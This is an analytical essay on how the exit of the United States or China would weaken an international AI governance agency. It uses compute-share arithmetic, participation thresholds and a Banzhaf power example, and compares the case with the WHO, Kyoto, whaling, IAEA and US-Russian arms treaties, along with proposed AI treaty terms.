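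China's share could also shrink while it remained a member. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) points out that government support has contributed substantially to the success of China's open-weight models and is not guaranteed to last. If Chinese companies kept their next models private, a later exit would remove little open-weight activity, though it would still remove whatever those companies trained.

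### Use and chip manufacture

An agency could instead govern the use of AI, with rules for how hospitals, employers or police forces may apply it. Those rules would apply to users in member countries. The United States has about 4% of the world's people and China about 17%, so if everyone used AI equally, neither exit would remove a large share of the users covered. Real use is less even, but such an agency would still resemble a health organisation in this respect.

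A US exit would do little damage to an agency that regulates the users of AI, but a great deal to one that regulates the companies that sell AI services. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic, so the two American companies take about 91% of the eight companies' combined revenue. A treaty on "the use of AI" would therefore need to specify whether it binds, for example, a hospital or the company that supplies the hospital's model.

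If an agency instead counted chips as they left the factory, Taiwan's absence would remove far more from the count than an American or a Chinese exit would. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI, although its US expansion began operating in 2025.

Taiwan might well be absent, because it is not a member of the United Nations and Beijing opposes its admission to organisations of states. An agency might have to exclude the government with authority over nearly all advanced AI chip production to gain China's 10% of the world's compute. It may be able to work with Taiwan without admitting it, since the IAEA inspects nuclear facilities there even though Taiwan is not a member. But founders who wanted to control chips at the factory would need to make such an arrangement before they decided whom to invite.

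### Participation thresholds and pivotal states

A participation threshold is the number of states, or the share of an activity, that must join before a treaty takes effect. It protects early joiners, because no country has to restrain itself until enough others are bound. *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements* (McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund, 2015) reports that almost all international environmental treaties have one. The paper models countries that choose the threshold by vote, shows that in theory they settle on an efficient coalition size, and tests this prediction with experiments. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change used a threshold of 55% of industrial countries' emissions, and a recent proposal for an AI agreement among middle powers uses 20% of world GDP and population.

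These thresholds normally apply only when a treaty first takes effect. Under Article 55 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets general rules for treaties, an agreement does not end merely because its membership later falls below the number needed to bring it into force. None of the arms control and environmental treaties that Finke surveyed has criteria that would void the whole treaty. An AI treaty could include such criteria. Without them, the agency would still exist legally, but members might no longer think their own restraint worthwhile if coverage fell below some level. The examples below call that level the "threshold", whether the treaty sets it or members only judge it for themselves.

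A state is pivotal when its exit would make a sufficient coalition insufficient. Suppose a coalition needs 55% of AI compute to be sufficient. The United States has 72% and meets that threshold alone, while all other countries together have 28% and fall short. Every sufficient coalition must therefore include the United States, and no other country is ever pivotal, so the United States alone decides whether the agency works.

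Now raise the threshold to 85%, and suppose that the remaining 18% belongs to six states with 3% each. The United States is still indispensable, but it needs another 13 points from somewhere. It can get them in two ways:

- With China, the total is 82%, and any one of the six small states is enough to reach 85%. There are 63 ways to choose at least one state from six, which makes 63 sufficient coalitions.
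- Without China, four small states bring the total only to 84%, so the United States needs at least five of them. There are six ways to choose five and one way to choose all six, which makes seven sufficient coalitions.

That makes 70 sufficient coalitions, and the United States is pivotal in all of them. China is pivotal in the 56 that include it and one, two, three or four small states (6, 15, 20 and 15 coalitions respectively), because the other members could not reach 85% without it. Each small state is pivotal in six coalitions. In one, it is the only small state with the United States and China, and in the other five, it and exactly four other small states join the United States without China.

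The Banzhaf index measures a state's influence by dividing the number of coalitions in which the state is pivotal by the total for all states. Here that total is 70 + 56 + (6 × 6) = 162, so the index is about 43% for the United States, 35% for China, and 4% for each small state.

China has less than a seventh of the American share of compute but about four-fifths of the American influence, because it is hard to replace. To make up for China's 10 points, the United States has to recruit four more of the six small states. Together, those six have nearly twice as much compute as China, but their combined influence index is 22%.

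This depends heavily on the threshold.

| Threshold | US index | Chinese index | Index of each small state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 75% | 95% | 1% | 1% |
| 85% | 43% | 35% | 4% |
| 95% | 16% | 16% | 11% |

If the agency needs members with 75% of the world's compute, the United States needs only three more points to reach that threshold. China then has no more influence than a state with 3%, and the agency would have little reason to make concessions to Beijing. If the threshold is 95%, no coalition can reach it without both the United States and China, so they have equal influence.

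The index poorly predicts how a Chinese exit would affect any particular agency, because it gives every possible coalition the same weight. Japan and the Netherlands are more likely to join the United States than to stay out while China joins. If every state is a member and China leaves, the rest still have 90% of the compute, enough to meet an 85% threshold. China becomes pivotal only if at least two of the six small states are also missing. If the six acted as a bloc, they and the United States would have 90% whenever they joined, and China would never be pivotal. China's influence at 85% therefore comes largely from disunity among the other holders of compute, which they can reduce.

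### One project outside the agency

Coverage may be the wrong measure if an agency's purpose is to prevent a catastrophe, because an agency with 99% coverage would still fail if the catastrophe came from the other 1%. In a post on countries that stay outside its proposed treaty, MIRI's governance team acknowledges that "it only takes one uncautious non-party AI project" to undo everyone else's restraint.

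If 1% of the 20 million or so H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were uncovered, that would be 200,000 chips. On the same assumptions as before, a training run of 10²⁶ operations needs about 29,000 H100s for 100 days. The uncovered 1% could carry out about seven such runs at once if its owners used it for nothing else, and China's 10% could carry out about 70. This is why Scher and colleagues argue that danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips as well as their proportion. If the world's stock triples and the share covered stays the same, three times as many chips are outside the agency.

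Better algorithms make the same chips more dangerous. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that trend continued, in a little over four years a developer could do with 10²⁴ operations what takes 10²⁶ today.

The value of partial coverage depends on how dangerous each uncovered project is. Suppose N projects are outside the agency, and each has an independent chance p of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. If p is 1%, ten projects give a chance of about 10%, and five give about 5%. Bringing half of them into the agency removes about half of the risk, so the share of projects covered is a reasonable guide to the share of risk removed. But if p is 50%, ten projects make disaster almost certain, and five still give a chance of 97%. The agency would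 then have to cover nearly every project to make much difference.

Belfield's agency, with its safety standards and inspections, makes the most sense if p is small. MIRI's researchers believe that p is very high for any project that reaches superintelligence (AI much more capable than humans at all mental tasks) with methods like today's. The formula also assumes that projects do not affect one another, which is doubtful because a company outside the agency might take more risks once its competitors had slowed down, or hire the researchers they no longer needed.

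MIRI replies that an agreement can work without every country if few chips are outside it. Members would refuse to sell AI chips and chipmaking machines to countries that stayed out, and the chips already there would wear out or become obsolete. Intelligence agencies would watch for large projects, and members would respond to them with sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage. A small country with a few thousand ageing chips would have little chance of building a frontier model before someone noticed.

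This is a good answer for small countries, but it assumes that the United States, China and their close allies are all members. It does not work for a US exit, which would put about 14 million H100-equivalents beyond the agency's reach, along with the companies that design most of the world's AI chips. MIRI's post acknowledges that a departing member with a large stock of chips would pose an unusually large risk. Its draft would oblige such a state to spend 12 months helping to neutralise its own chip clusters, and the other members could still act against it afterwards if it raced towards superintelligence. But a government that left to build more powerful AI would have good reason to refuse, and few countries could force the United States or China to comply.

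For an agency meant to halt frontier development, a better measure is how long it would take someone outside the halt to catch up. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too, but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably need a couple of years. Finke puts the American lead over China at about seven months.

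By this measure, if the United States and China were the only members, a Chinese exit would shorten the halt from about two years to about six months, even though the share of compute covered would fall only from 82% to 72%. A US exit would leave no delay, because the leading developers would be free to continue.

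## Why exits from other bodies removed less, and where they did not

When a country leaves an international body, the body can lose funding, part of the activity it oversees, or both. A country's share of the funding may be much larger or smaller than its share of the activity. The United States, for example, owed more than a fifth of the World Health Organization's compulsory dues but has about 4% of the world's people.

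An AI agency would find it easier to replace a departing country's money than its inspectors' access to that country's data centres, which no budget increase could restore. The World Health Organization (WHO) has a core budget of $4.2 billion for 2026 and 2027 together, or about $2.1 billion a year. Chatham House, a London think tank, cites an industry estimate that the biggest cloud companies would make $527 billion of capital investments in 2026. An AI agency with the WHO's budget would cost about 0.4% of that, so a few rich governments could pay for it if they wanted it to survive.

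### The WHO and UNESCO

The US government says it left the WHO on 22 January 2026. In recent years it had paid about $111 million a year in dues and $570 million in voluntary contributions, according to *US Withdrawal from the World Health Organization*, a fact sheet from the US health department (HHS). *The U.S. Government and the World Health Organization* (2025), a guide from the American health policy research group KFF, puts the US share of total WHO revenue in 2022 and 2023 at 15.6%, the largest of any donor.

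The United States' share of the WHO's field is harder to measure. Population is one rough guide, and the WHO's outbreak reports are another. Quah, Jin and Hammer (2026), in *Reporting trends and seasonality in the World Health Organization's Disease Outbreak News*, counted 3,077 such reports between 1996 and 2023. Of these, 246 were about the Americas, including at least 26 about Brazil, so at most about 7% were about the United States. China was the subject of 269, more than any other country. The reports are a poor guide to where people fall ill, because the WHO chooses which outbreaks to report partly by whether a country needs international help, and rich countries seldom do.

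The American share of the budget was already smaller at UNESCO, the UN's educational, scientific and cultural agency. The United States provides 8% and will leave at the end of December 2026, according to UN News' *UN laments US withdrawal from its educational and cultural agency* (2025). The National Park Service's *World Heritage in the United States* lists 26 World Heritage sites in the country. QNA's *With Qatari Participation, UNESCO World Heritage Committee Inscribes 25 New Sites* reports that the world total reached 1,273 in July 2026.

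| Body | What is counted | US share |
|---|---|---|
| WHO | Compulsory dues | 22% |
| WHO | All revenue, 2022–2023 | 15.6% |
| WHO | World population | About 4% |
| WHO | Outbreak reports, 1996–2023 | At most 7% |
| UNESCO | Budget | 8% |
| UNESCO | World Heritage sites | 2% |

Even 2% overstates what UNESCO stands to lose in heritage sites, because the World Heritage Convention is a separate treaty and a country can leave UNESCO and keep its sites on the list. In 2019, when the United States was outside UNESCO, the World Heritage Committee added a group of buildings by the American architect Frank Lloyd Wright. The committee also has little power over the sites. According to the National Park Service, governments keep full authority over their own sites, while the committee can list them, offer help and warn that they are in danger.

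UNESCO had prepared for the loss of American money. Its director-general, Audrey Azoulay, said that other contributions had offset the decline and that private donations had doubled since 2018. She had good reason to sound reassuring, but *Here We Go Again*, an analysis from the University of California research institute IGCC, also credits her with a strategy to protect UNESCO against "America risk".

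The WHO was hurt more, cutting its core budget for 2026 and 2027 by about a fifth, from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion. By mid-2026 it had lost nearly a quarter of its staff, and member states warned that it was becoming less able to respond to emergencies, according to Health Policy Watch's *Operational Risks Amidst WHO Cuts*. It lost this capacity even though nearly all of the world's patients still lived in its member states.

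Higher dues from WHO's other members replaced part of the American money. WHO's *Assessed contributions* (2025), a paper for its executive board, left the American dues out of the budget instead of dividing them among the other members. But members were already planning to raise all dues by 20%. On the paper's figures, the increase raised the other members' total from about $448 million in 2025 to $537 million in 2026. The extra $90 million covers most of the roughly $126 million the United States owed for 2025, but none of its much larger voluntary contributions.

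China's share of the dues rose from 15% to 20% at the same time, because the UN had updated the scale used to set them. With the United States gone, China owes about 26% of the remaining dues, so the WHO would lose a larger share if China left next than it did when the United States left.

The legal position is still in dispute. When the United States joined the WHO in 1948, it reserved the right to leave on a year's notice, provided it paid what it owed. About $280 million for 2024 and 2025 remains unpaid, and in May 2026 member states agreed to suspend the American vote from May 2027 if the debt is still outstanding (Health Policy Watch's *World Health Assembly to Suspend USA’s Voting Rights, Retains Iran’s*). The WHO has a legal claim on a country that has already stopped paying and recalled its staff. An AI agency could similarly have a right to inspect data centres but no practical way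 to enter them.

### Laboratories and data

Population figures understate what the WHO could lose, because its work also depends on laboratories and expertise, which are much more concentrated than patients. Since 1949 the WHO's policy has been to use national research institutes instead of building its own. *WHO Collaborating Centres* (Doherty, Tuler and colleagues, 2026) counts over 800 collaborating centres in more than 80 countries. The centres normally pay for the work themselves, so their contribution does not appear in the WHO's budget.

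For influenza, for example, laboratories in over 130 countries collect virus samples from patients throughout the year and send them to seven main centres, which help choose the strains for each season's vaccines. According to WHO's *Science, surveillance and solidarity* (2026), the seven centres are in only six countries: Australia, China, Japan, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. One is at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, so the United States has at least a seventh of the capacity at this level, far more than its 4% share of the world's population.

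The CDC kept some role in the network after the United States left the WHO. Its scientists joined the WHO's vaccine meeting by video in February 2026, a month after the departure (Michigan Public's *Despite U.S. pull out from WHO, reps were (virtually) at the table* (2026)). But Michigan Public (2025) had already reported that fewer samples were reaching the CDC and the wider network after the United States gave notice. The WHO would not disclose how many fewer, so the size of the loss is unknown.

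The United States has a strong reason to keep taking part in the WHO flu network. Flu strains cross borders, and the CDC normally receives thousands of samples from abroad, along with about a dozen viruses from the network that can serve as raw material for a pandemic vaccine. A leading state that left an AI agency would need the other members less. Its own companies would already have the chips and the models, and the agency would need the state's information more than the state would need the agency's.

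### The Kyoto Protocol

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 limited the greenhouse gas emissions of industrialised countries. To take effect, it needed 55 parties, including industrialised countries that together produced at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States had produced 36%. It signed the protocol but never ratified it, and President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001. This was a refusal to join rather than an exit, but it left the protocol without the American share of emissions, as an exit would have.

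The other industrialised countries had 64% between them, including Russia's 17%. Without Russia the total could reach only 47%, so Russian ratification "became vital", in the words of UN News' *UN’s Kyoto treaty against global warming comes into force* (2005).

At first, Japan was in the same position as Russia. It had about 8.5%, and Australia, with 2%, was also refusing to ratify. If Japan had refused too, the remaining countries would have had only about 53%. Japan and the European Union ratified in 2002, but Russia waited, which gave it more bargaining power than its share alone would have. By 2004 the ratifying countries had 44%, and apart from the United States only Russia was large enough to bring the total above 55%.

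Russia used that power to win concessions. In 2001 the other parties raised the credit it could claim for carbon absorbed by its managed forests from 17.6 million to 33 million tonnes a year. In May 2004 the EU agreed terms for Russia's entry to the World Trade Organization, and President Vladimir Putin said that this would help his country's attitude to Kyoto. The original deal had already given Russia spare emission rights to sell, because it set Russia's limit at its 1990 level and Russian industry had shrunk greatly since then. But the American refusal made those rights less valuable by removing the largest likely buyer.

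The Kyoto Protocol took effect in February 2005 and bound 35 developed countries, according to the US Congressional Research Service (2005). Replacing the American share of emissions meant accepting a weaker limit on Russia. A coverage figure would not show this, because all of a member's emissions count as governed, however generous its limit is.

The protocol covered much less of the world's emissions than the 55% rule suggests, because the rule counted only industrialised countries and developing countries had no limits. By about 2010, the countries with limits produced roughly a quarter of the world's carbon dioxide. In the second round of limits, which began in 2013 without Canada, Japan or Russia, the share was about 15%. Hanley (2005), in *Global Warming Treaty Set to Take Effect*, reported that the protocol might prevent only a tenth of a projected 30% rise in world emissions between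 1990 and 2010.

A threshold based on 1990 emissions could not reflect China's rapid growth afterwards, and AI compute changes much faster than emissions. If an AI treaty used each country's 2026 compute as its base, and the world's stock kept tripling every year, the base would represent only a third of the total a year later.

### Whaling

Japan left the International Whaling Commission on 30 June 2019 and resumed commercial whaling the next day. The commission has banned commercial whaling since the 1980s, but its convention lets members issue their own permits for scientific research. Japan had used such permits to kill about 640 whales a year, roughly two-fifths of the large whales that hunters reported killing worldwide.

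After Japan left the commission, its catch fell to about 300 whales a year. The research permits had been its legal basis for hunting in the Antarctic, and it gave up that hunt and confined its whalers to its own waters. Demand for whale meat was also weak. The share of reported whaling done outside the commission rose from almost nothing to about a quarter, while the total number of whales killed fell.

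The whaling commission lost little control over hunting because it had little before the exit. Norway and Iceland have hunted whales commercially as members because both formally exempted themselves from the ban. An AI agency could have the same weakness if its members were free to exempt training runs from inspection on national security grounds. An exit would then look serious, but the agency would lose access only to the training runs that the departing member had not already exempted.

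### The nuclear agency analogy

The IAEA is the usual model for an AI agency, and it would probably lose few of its inspected sites if a great power left. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons must place all their nuclear material under IAEA inspection. The five states the treaty recognises as nuclear powers, which include the United States and China, have no such duty. Each has volunteered some civil facilities, but the IAEA inspects only a few of them. The United States has more than a fifth of the world's nuclear power reactors but a tiny share of the inspected sites.

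An American exit would still hurt the IAEA. The United States pays about a quarter of the agency's regular budget, and the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico has trained its inspectors for decades. American diplomatic pressure also makes it harder for a country to ignore what the inspectors find. As with the WHO, the agency would lose money and expertise, but most of the sites it inspects would remain.

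IAEA inspectors look for countries that are secretly turning civil nuclear material into weapons. They have no reason to check the United States for this, because it openly has nuclear weapons. Frontier AI rules, by contrast, would apply to the most advanced developers, so an AI agency would mainly have to inspect American and Chinese ones.

Governments could instead copy the IAEA's pattern exactly, leaving the United States and China free to develop AI while inspectors checked everyone else. Such an agency might be worthwhile if the main danger was the spread of AI to reckless governments. It would also survive a great power's exit fairly well, since the 18% of AI compute in other countries would stay under inspection. But it would be stable because it left out nearly all frontier training, which Belfield and others most want an agency to govern.

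Chatham House argues that neither leading state will accept the alternative at present, because the United States has no incentive to bind its AI industry through international agreements and China cannot let outsiders examine confidential model parameters or training processes. The point about China does not rule out all inspection, since the remote checks Belfield describes would show whether a chip was busy without exposing the model.

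Great powers have also let international inspectors in before. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has inspected sites in the United States, Russia and China. It was easier for those governments to open their plants because they had agreed to give up chemical weapons altogether, and no government has made that commitment about frontier AI.

### Treaties with two parties

The United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of weapons that both considered vital. Their Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. They had destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991. Each country also kept inspectors at the gates of one of the other's missile plants for 13 years.

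The United States accused Russia of deploying a missile banned by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, and complained that China, which had never joined, was free to build such weapons. Russia had already suspended its participation when the United States left the treaty on 2 August 2019. Sixteen days later, the United States tested a missile that the treaty would have prohibited. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited defences against nuclear missiles, had also ended when the United States left it in 2002.

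If two countries have equal arsenals and one leaves a treaty limiting them, the loss is total in practice, because each country accepted limits only in return for the other's. The coverage formula shows a loss of only half.

Cooperation can also break down before any country leaves. New START, the last treaty to limit American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, let each country carry out up to 18 inspections a year in the other. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, but both countries remained parties until the treaty expired in February 2026.

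Leaving a treaty does not undo everything it achieved. The missiles destroyed under the INF Treaty stayed destroyed after it ended, and the United States and Russia needed time and money to build new ones. Dismantling AI hardware would give less lasting protection if the owner could buy and install new chips within months.

### The closest comparison

The US-Russian treaties are the best guide to an agency that limits frontier training. Such an agency would have to inspect the great powers themselves, and each would accept limits mainly because its rival did. If the United States and China were the only members and China left, the United States would have little reason to keep limits it had accepted in exchange for Chinese ones, even though coverage by the formula would still be 72%.

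The United States and China are less evenly matched in AI than the United States and the Soviet Union were in nuclear weapons. The United States has about seven times as much compute as China, so it could keep some modest safety rules after a Chinese exit and probably stay ahead. China would have no such lead if the United States left.

Kyoto is a better guide to an agency that sets safety standards, because partial coverage is worth more for that kind of agency. A tonne of carbon dioxide that Germany does not emit helps the climate whatever the United States does. Similarly, if members test their own models before release, there are fewer untested models in the world. An agency that included every country except the United States would cover 28% of AI compute, about the share of world emissions that Kyoto covered in its first round.

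Kyoto's supporters could still reach 55% without the United States if Russia joined, but an AI agency could not reach 55% of the world's compute without the United States, whoever else joined. Its founders could lower the threshold to 20%, but countries other than the United States and China have only 18%. China's membership would then be decisive, as Russia's was in 2004, and China could demand weaker rules in exchange for joining.

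## How the remaining members would respond

The coverage figures so far assume that when one state leaves, the others stay. If China left an agency that included every country, 90% of the world's AI compute would remain inside it. If the United States then left as well, coverage would fall to 18%, so the departure of a state with 10% of the compute would have led to a loss of 82 percentage points. The likelihood of a second departure depends on what the members were achieving together, and on whether the other leading state would do better by staying or by leaving too.

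### What members achieve together

Protection from AI disasters is a public good, meaning countries benefit from it whether or not they helped provide it. Economists sort public goods by how individual contributions combine.

The benefit of some goods depends on everyone's total effort. Cutting carbon emissions is an example, and so is much of the work that Belfield's agency would do, such as testing models before release. Other developers can also learn from every accident that a company reports. If a country with a tenth of the models leaves, roughly a tenth of the benefit is lost. The remaining members' tests are as useful as before, and in theory those members may do a little more to make up for the shortfall.

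With other goods, the weakest contributor determines the result. A sea wall around an island fails if one landowner leaves a gap. A worldwide ban on superintelligence works the same way if a single project could cause the catastrophe. So does keeping a dangerous model secret when several countries hold copies, because thieves need only the worst-guarded one. Once one member stops contributing, the others get little for their own effort and have reason to stop too, so the agency can lose far more than the departing member's contribution.

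A third group of goods needs only one successful effort, as when a single country deflects an asteroid. Safety research is often like this. If one laboratory finds a reliable way to detect deception by an AI model and publishes it, everyone can use it. An exit does harm here only if the departing state's researchers are the ones who make the discovery and they no longer share it. That is a bigger worry with the United States, which has the leading laboratories, but American companies already publish safety research without an agency requiring it.

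Many tasks combine these types. One laboratory can discover a safety method, but every developer has to adopt it. If a single model without it could cause a disaster, everyone's safety depends on the slowest developer to adopt it. An agency with several jobs would therefore not lose them all at once. Even if an exit made its limits on training pointless, its research exchange could continue.

### The other leading state's choice

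If the United States or China leaves, the other must either keep following the rules and let its rival gain an advantage, or drop them and add its own risky projects to its rival's.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the remaining state would lose 5 units by falling behind and 100 in a catastrophe. Each percentage point of catastrophe risk then adds an expected loss of 1 unit. The state should stay only if its own restraint cuts the probability of catastrophe by more than 5 percentage points.

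Suppose the probability is 20% if neither state accepts limits, 12% if only the United States does, and 18% if only China does. American restraint has the larger effect in this example because more frontier development takes place in the United States.

| Who has to choose | Expected cost of staying | Expected cost of leaving |
|---|---|---|
| The United States, after a Chinese exit | 12 + 5 = 17 | 20 |
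| China, after a US exit | 18 + 5 = 23 | 20 |

On these numbers the United States would stay and China would leave, but small changes would reverse both decisions. If the United States lost 10 by falling behind, because it has a lead to lose, its total loss from staying would be 22 and it would leave. If China were already so far behind that staying added only 1 to its losses, its total would be 19 and it would stay.

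How much ground a member loses by staying depends as much on the agency's rules as on the rivalry. Safety tests that delay a release by a few weeks might lose it very little, while a halt to frontier training could give up the whole lead. Governments also have to believe in the danger to stay. A government that put the probability of catastrophe at 2% would leave in every version of this example except the one where the loss from staying is 1, because restraint can't lower a 2% probability by 5 percentage points.

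If China left first, American companies would have a simple argument for following, which is that the limits now helped their Chinese competitors. The argument for staying would rest on the American lead of about seven months, which would let Washington keep its testing and inspection rules for a while and see what Chinese developers did without the limits. A halt would use up that lead much faster than those rules would.

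If the United States left first, China would find limits on the size of training runs much harder to justify than safety standards. It would be holding back while the front-runners pulled further ahead, and its restraint would do little about the models it had most reason to fear. It might still keep some safety standards. Beijing already makes companies register chatbots before offering them to the public, for its own political reasons, so additional tests would be a modest burden. China would also gain standing with the other members as the leading power that stayed.

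A promise to stay whatever happens makes it more attractive to be the first to leave. In the same example, suppose the probability of catastrophe is 5% while both states accept limits, and a state that leaves alone gains 10 by getting ahead. If China left and the United States stayed, China's expected loss would be 12 − 10 = 2, compared with 5 if it remained a member. If China expected the United States to follow, its expected loss from leaving would be 20. Fear of a collapse could therefore keep both states in the agreement, as long as neither government expected the other to stay after it left.

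### What states have done after an exit

The Paris Agreement on climate change is evidence that the remaining members would stay. The United States has left it twice, and Finke notes that no other party has used the exit clause. But members can stay and do less. New climate plans were due by February 2025, and only 57 of 194 parties had submitted one by that September.

Treaties between military rivals have fared worse. When the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in June 2002, Russia said the next day that it no longer considered itself bound by START II, a separate agreement on nuclear warheads that had not yet taken effect. After the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty ended in 2019, Russia promised not to deploy the missiles the treaty had banned unless the United States did so first. The American government said Russia had already deployed some, and Russia withdrew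 the promise in 2025.

After Japan abandoned naval limits in the 1930s, three of the remaining powers kept limits but allowed themselves to loosen them. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 had limited the warships of five countries, and Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would terminate the treaty. Britain, the United States and France then signed a new treaty that let them exceed its limits if a country outside it built bigger ships. In 1938 they raised the maximum size of a battleship from 35,000 to 45,000 tons.

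An AI agreement could include a similar clause that allowed members larger training runs if a state outside the agreement started them. The remaining leading state would lose less ground by staying, and the agency would keep its inspectors and safety tests even as the limits rose. The clause would work badly for a ban on superintelligence, because matching the rival would mean building what the members want to prevent.

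### Between notice and exit

Notice periods vary widely among the treaties that Finke surveyed and those that Scher and colleagues consulted for MIRI's draft.

| Treaty | Notice required | Other terms |
|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention | 3 months | State must cite extraordinary events |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 90 days | State must cite extraordinary events |
| START I (nuclear weapons) | 6 months | State must cite extraordinary events |
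| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | 12 months | Exit cannot take effect while the state is in an armed conflict |
| Paris Agreement | 1 year | No notice in the first 3 years |
| Vienna Convention on the ozone layer | 1 year | No notice in the first 4 years |
| Washington Naval Treaty | 2 years | One party's notice ended the treaty for all |

The departing state must cite extraordinary events, but it decides for itself whether they have endangered its "supreme interests". Other members can object but can rarely stop it from leaving.

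Finke proposes four months for AI, under an agreement among NATO members and China that caps training compute. He bases this on how soon an outsider could build a data centre big enough for a training run at the cap. The fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale frontier data centre takes 12 months, but one company completed a frontier facility in around four, so he uses the shorter time.

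The figure depends on two stated assumptions, that members cannot reliably detect or prevent an outsider's build-up and that construction does not get any faster. Good monitoring of chip sales would give members earlier warning and allow a longer notice period.

A leading state's exit is a different problem because that state already has its data centres. With four months' notice, the cap and inspections would apply until about day 120. The state could spend that time preparing data and code, then start training the day after it left. A 100-day training run would finish a little over seven months after the announcement, and the remaining members would have until then to negotiate or prepare. If one of them ordered a new gigawatt data centre on the day of the announcement and matched the fastest planned schedule, the data centre would still be about five months from completion when the training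 run ended.

The notice period also puts pressure on the other leading state to act early. A lawful exit does not automatically release anyone else from a treaty, so each state that wants to follow has to give its own notice. If the United States gave four months' notice and China waited until the last day to respond, China would remain under the cap for four months after American companies were free of it. Under a 12-month rule, that gap would be a year. A longer period gives diplomats more time but also gives the second state a stronger reason to announce its exit at once.

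That second notice need not be final, because the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a state take back its notice at any time before it takes effect. China could give notice as a precaution and cancel it if Washington changed its mind. The danger is that companies in both countries would start preparing for the end of the limits as soon as they saw two notices.

### Leaving MIRI's agreement

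Scher and colleagues would require a departing state to give 12 months' notice and to either place its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment under control approved by the agreement's governing council or make them permanently unusable. Inspectors would certify that the state could no longer develop dangerous AI.

After a country left, the remaining members could still take what the draft calls "Protective Actions" against it. These range from cyberattacks on AI projects to military strikes on data centres, but members would try sanctions and other peaceful measures first where time allows. The drafters acknowledge that such terms go beyond what they found in earlier treaties, but include them because a country that left to race for superintelligence might lead others to do the same.

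The governing council would start with two members, the United States and China. It would appoint the head of the technical staff and set the budget, which council members would fund. All its decisions would need consensus, and either member could veto the technical staff's decisions. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to give written approval on the spot for any training run large enough to need permission.

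The arrangement gives each state good reason to trust that the other cannot change the rules alone, but it works poorly if one of them leaves. If China left before the council had admitted anyone else, the United States would be the council's only member. Decisions by consensus would then require only American consent, and Washington would have to pay the whole budget. Other countries joined an agreement in which two rivals checked each other, and they might not want to stay in one that a single power ran.

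The other members could face problems before the exit takes effect, because the draft's article on withdrawal does not suspend the departing state's veto during its 12 months of notice. Inspecting a suspicious site requires the council's consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection on its own territory when the other members most wanted one. They would then have to rely on their intelligence services, which the draft already encourages them to use.

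### Why costly exit deters joining

Hard exit terms might stop a member from leaving, but a government will consider them before joining. Scher and colleagues estimated that 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At that price, the roughly 14 million H100-equivalents in the United States would cost nearly $440 billion. This overstates the cost of the chips, since newer ones provide the same compute for less money, but it leaves out chipmaking equipment. An American president would have to tell Congress that leaving the agreement meant giving up almost all the hardware that the country's AI industry depends on.

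Finke expects governments to want agreements on AI to be easier to leave, because their views of the risks and benefits may change faster than in other fields. He argues that they are more likely to break an agreement that leaves them too little freedom. This matters because the great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations, given his assumption that no one can switch off another state's chips.

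The terms would also be hard to enforce against a state that no longer cared about them. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon three years after leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the Security Council sanctions that followed did not make it disarm. The United States and China can each veto such sanctions.

Scher and colleagues mention some stronger measures that they left out of their draft. American and Chinese officials could install switches in each other's chip clusters, so that either government could permanently disable the other's. New chips could need regular approval from several countries to keep working. Members could also put important data centres in third countries, which could seize them after an exit. These measures would work without the departing state's cooperation, which makes them more convincing than a promise to dismantle. But governments would have to accept far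 more when joining, and it is hard to imagine the Senate approving a Chinese off switch in American data centres.

Finke would instead have the agreement end after five years unless its members extended it for another two. A new organisation would use those years to work out when it would be safe to relax the cap. A government might accept strict limits for five years that it would never accept indefinitely. If no outsider could realistically build frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause. Under the Vienna Convention, a party to a treaty without one can normally leave only if all the others agree.

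Finke points out that under a fixed term, companies expecting the limits to lapse can spend the final years preparing to race. But if the aim is only to keep the United States and China in the agency, a fixed term looks more promising than a heavy exit penalty, because each can wait for the end date instead of leaving.

### Threats to leave

A state can also damage an agency without leaving. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that dissatisfied members of an organisation can leave, which he called exit, or complain and press for change from within, which he called voice. The possibility of exit can make voice more effective, because other members listen more carefully to someone they might lose.

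Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an agency is worth 100 to its other members with the United States inside and 30 without it. If the United States threatens to leave unless they weaken the rules, they are better off accepting any change that leaves the agency worth more than 30. The United States could therefore remove up to 70% of the agency's value to them while remaining a member, and coverage would stay at 100%.

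North Korea showed in 1993 how much a threat to leave can achieve. It gave notice that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, obtained direct talks with the United States, and suspended its withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect. In 1994 the United States promised it fuel oil and help in obtaining two nuclear reactors in return for freezing its existing nuclear programme.

A threat to leave has to be believable to work. If everyone knows that leaving would hurt the United States more than staying, the other members can refuse to give way. Harsh exit terms discourage states from joining, but one argument for them is that they also make threats to leave less convincing. Hirschman also observed that nobody can fully exit from a public good. A government that left an AI agency would still face the risks the agency existed to reduce, and if it took those risks seriously, it would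 hesitate to carry out its threat.

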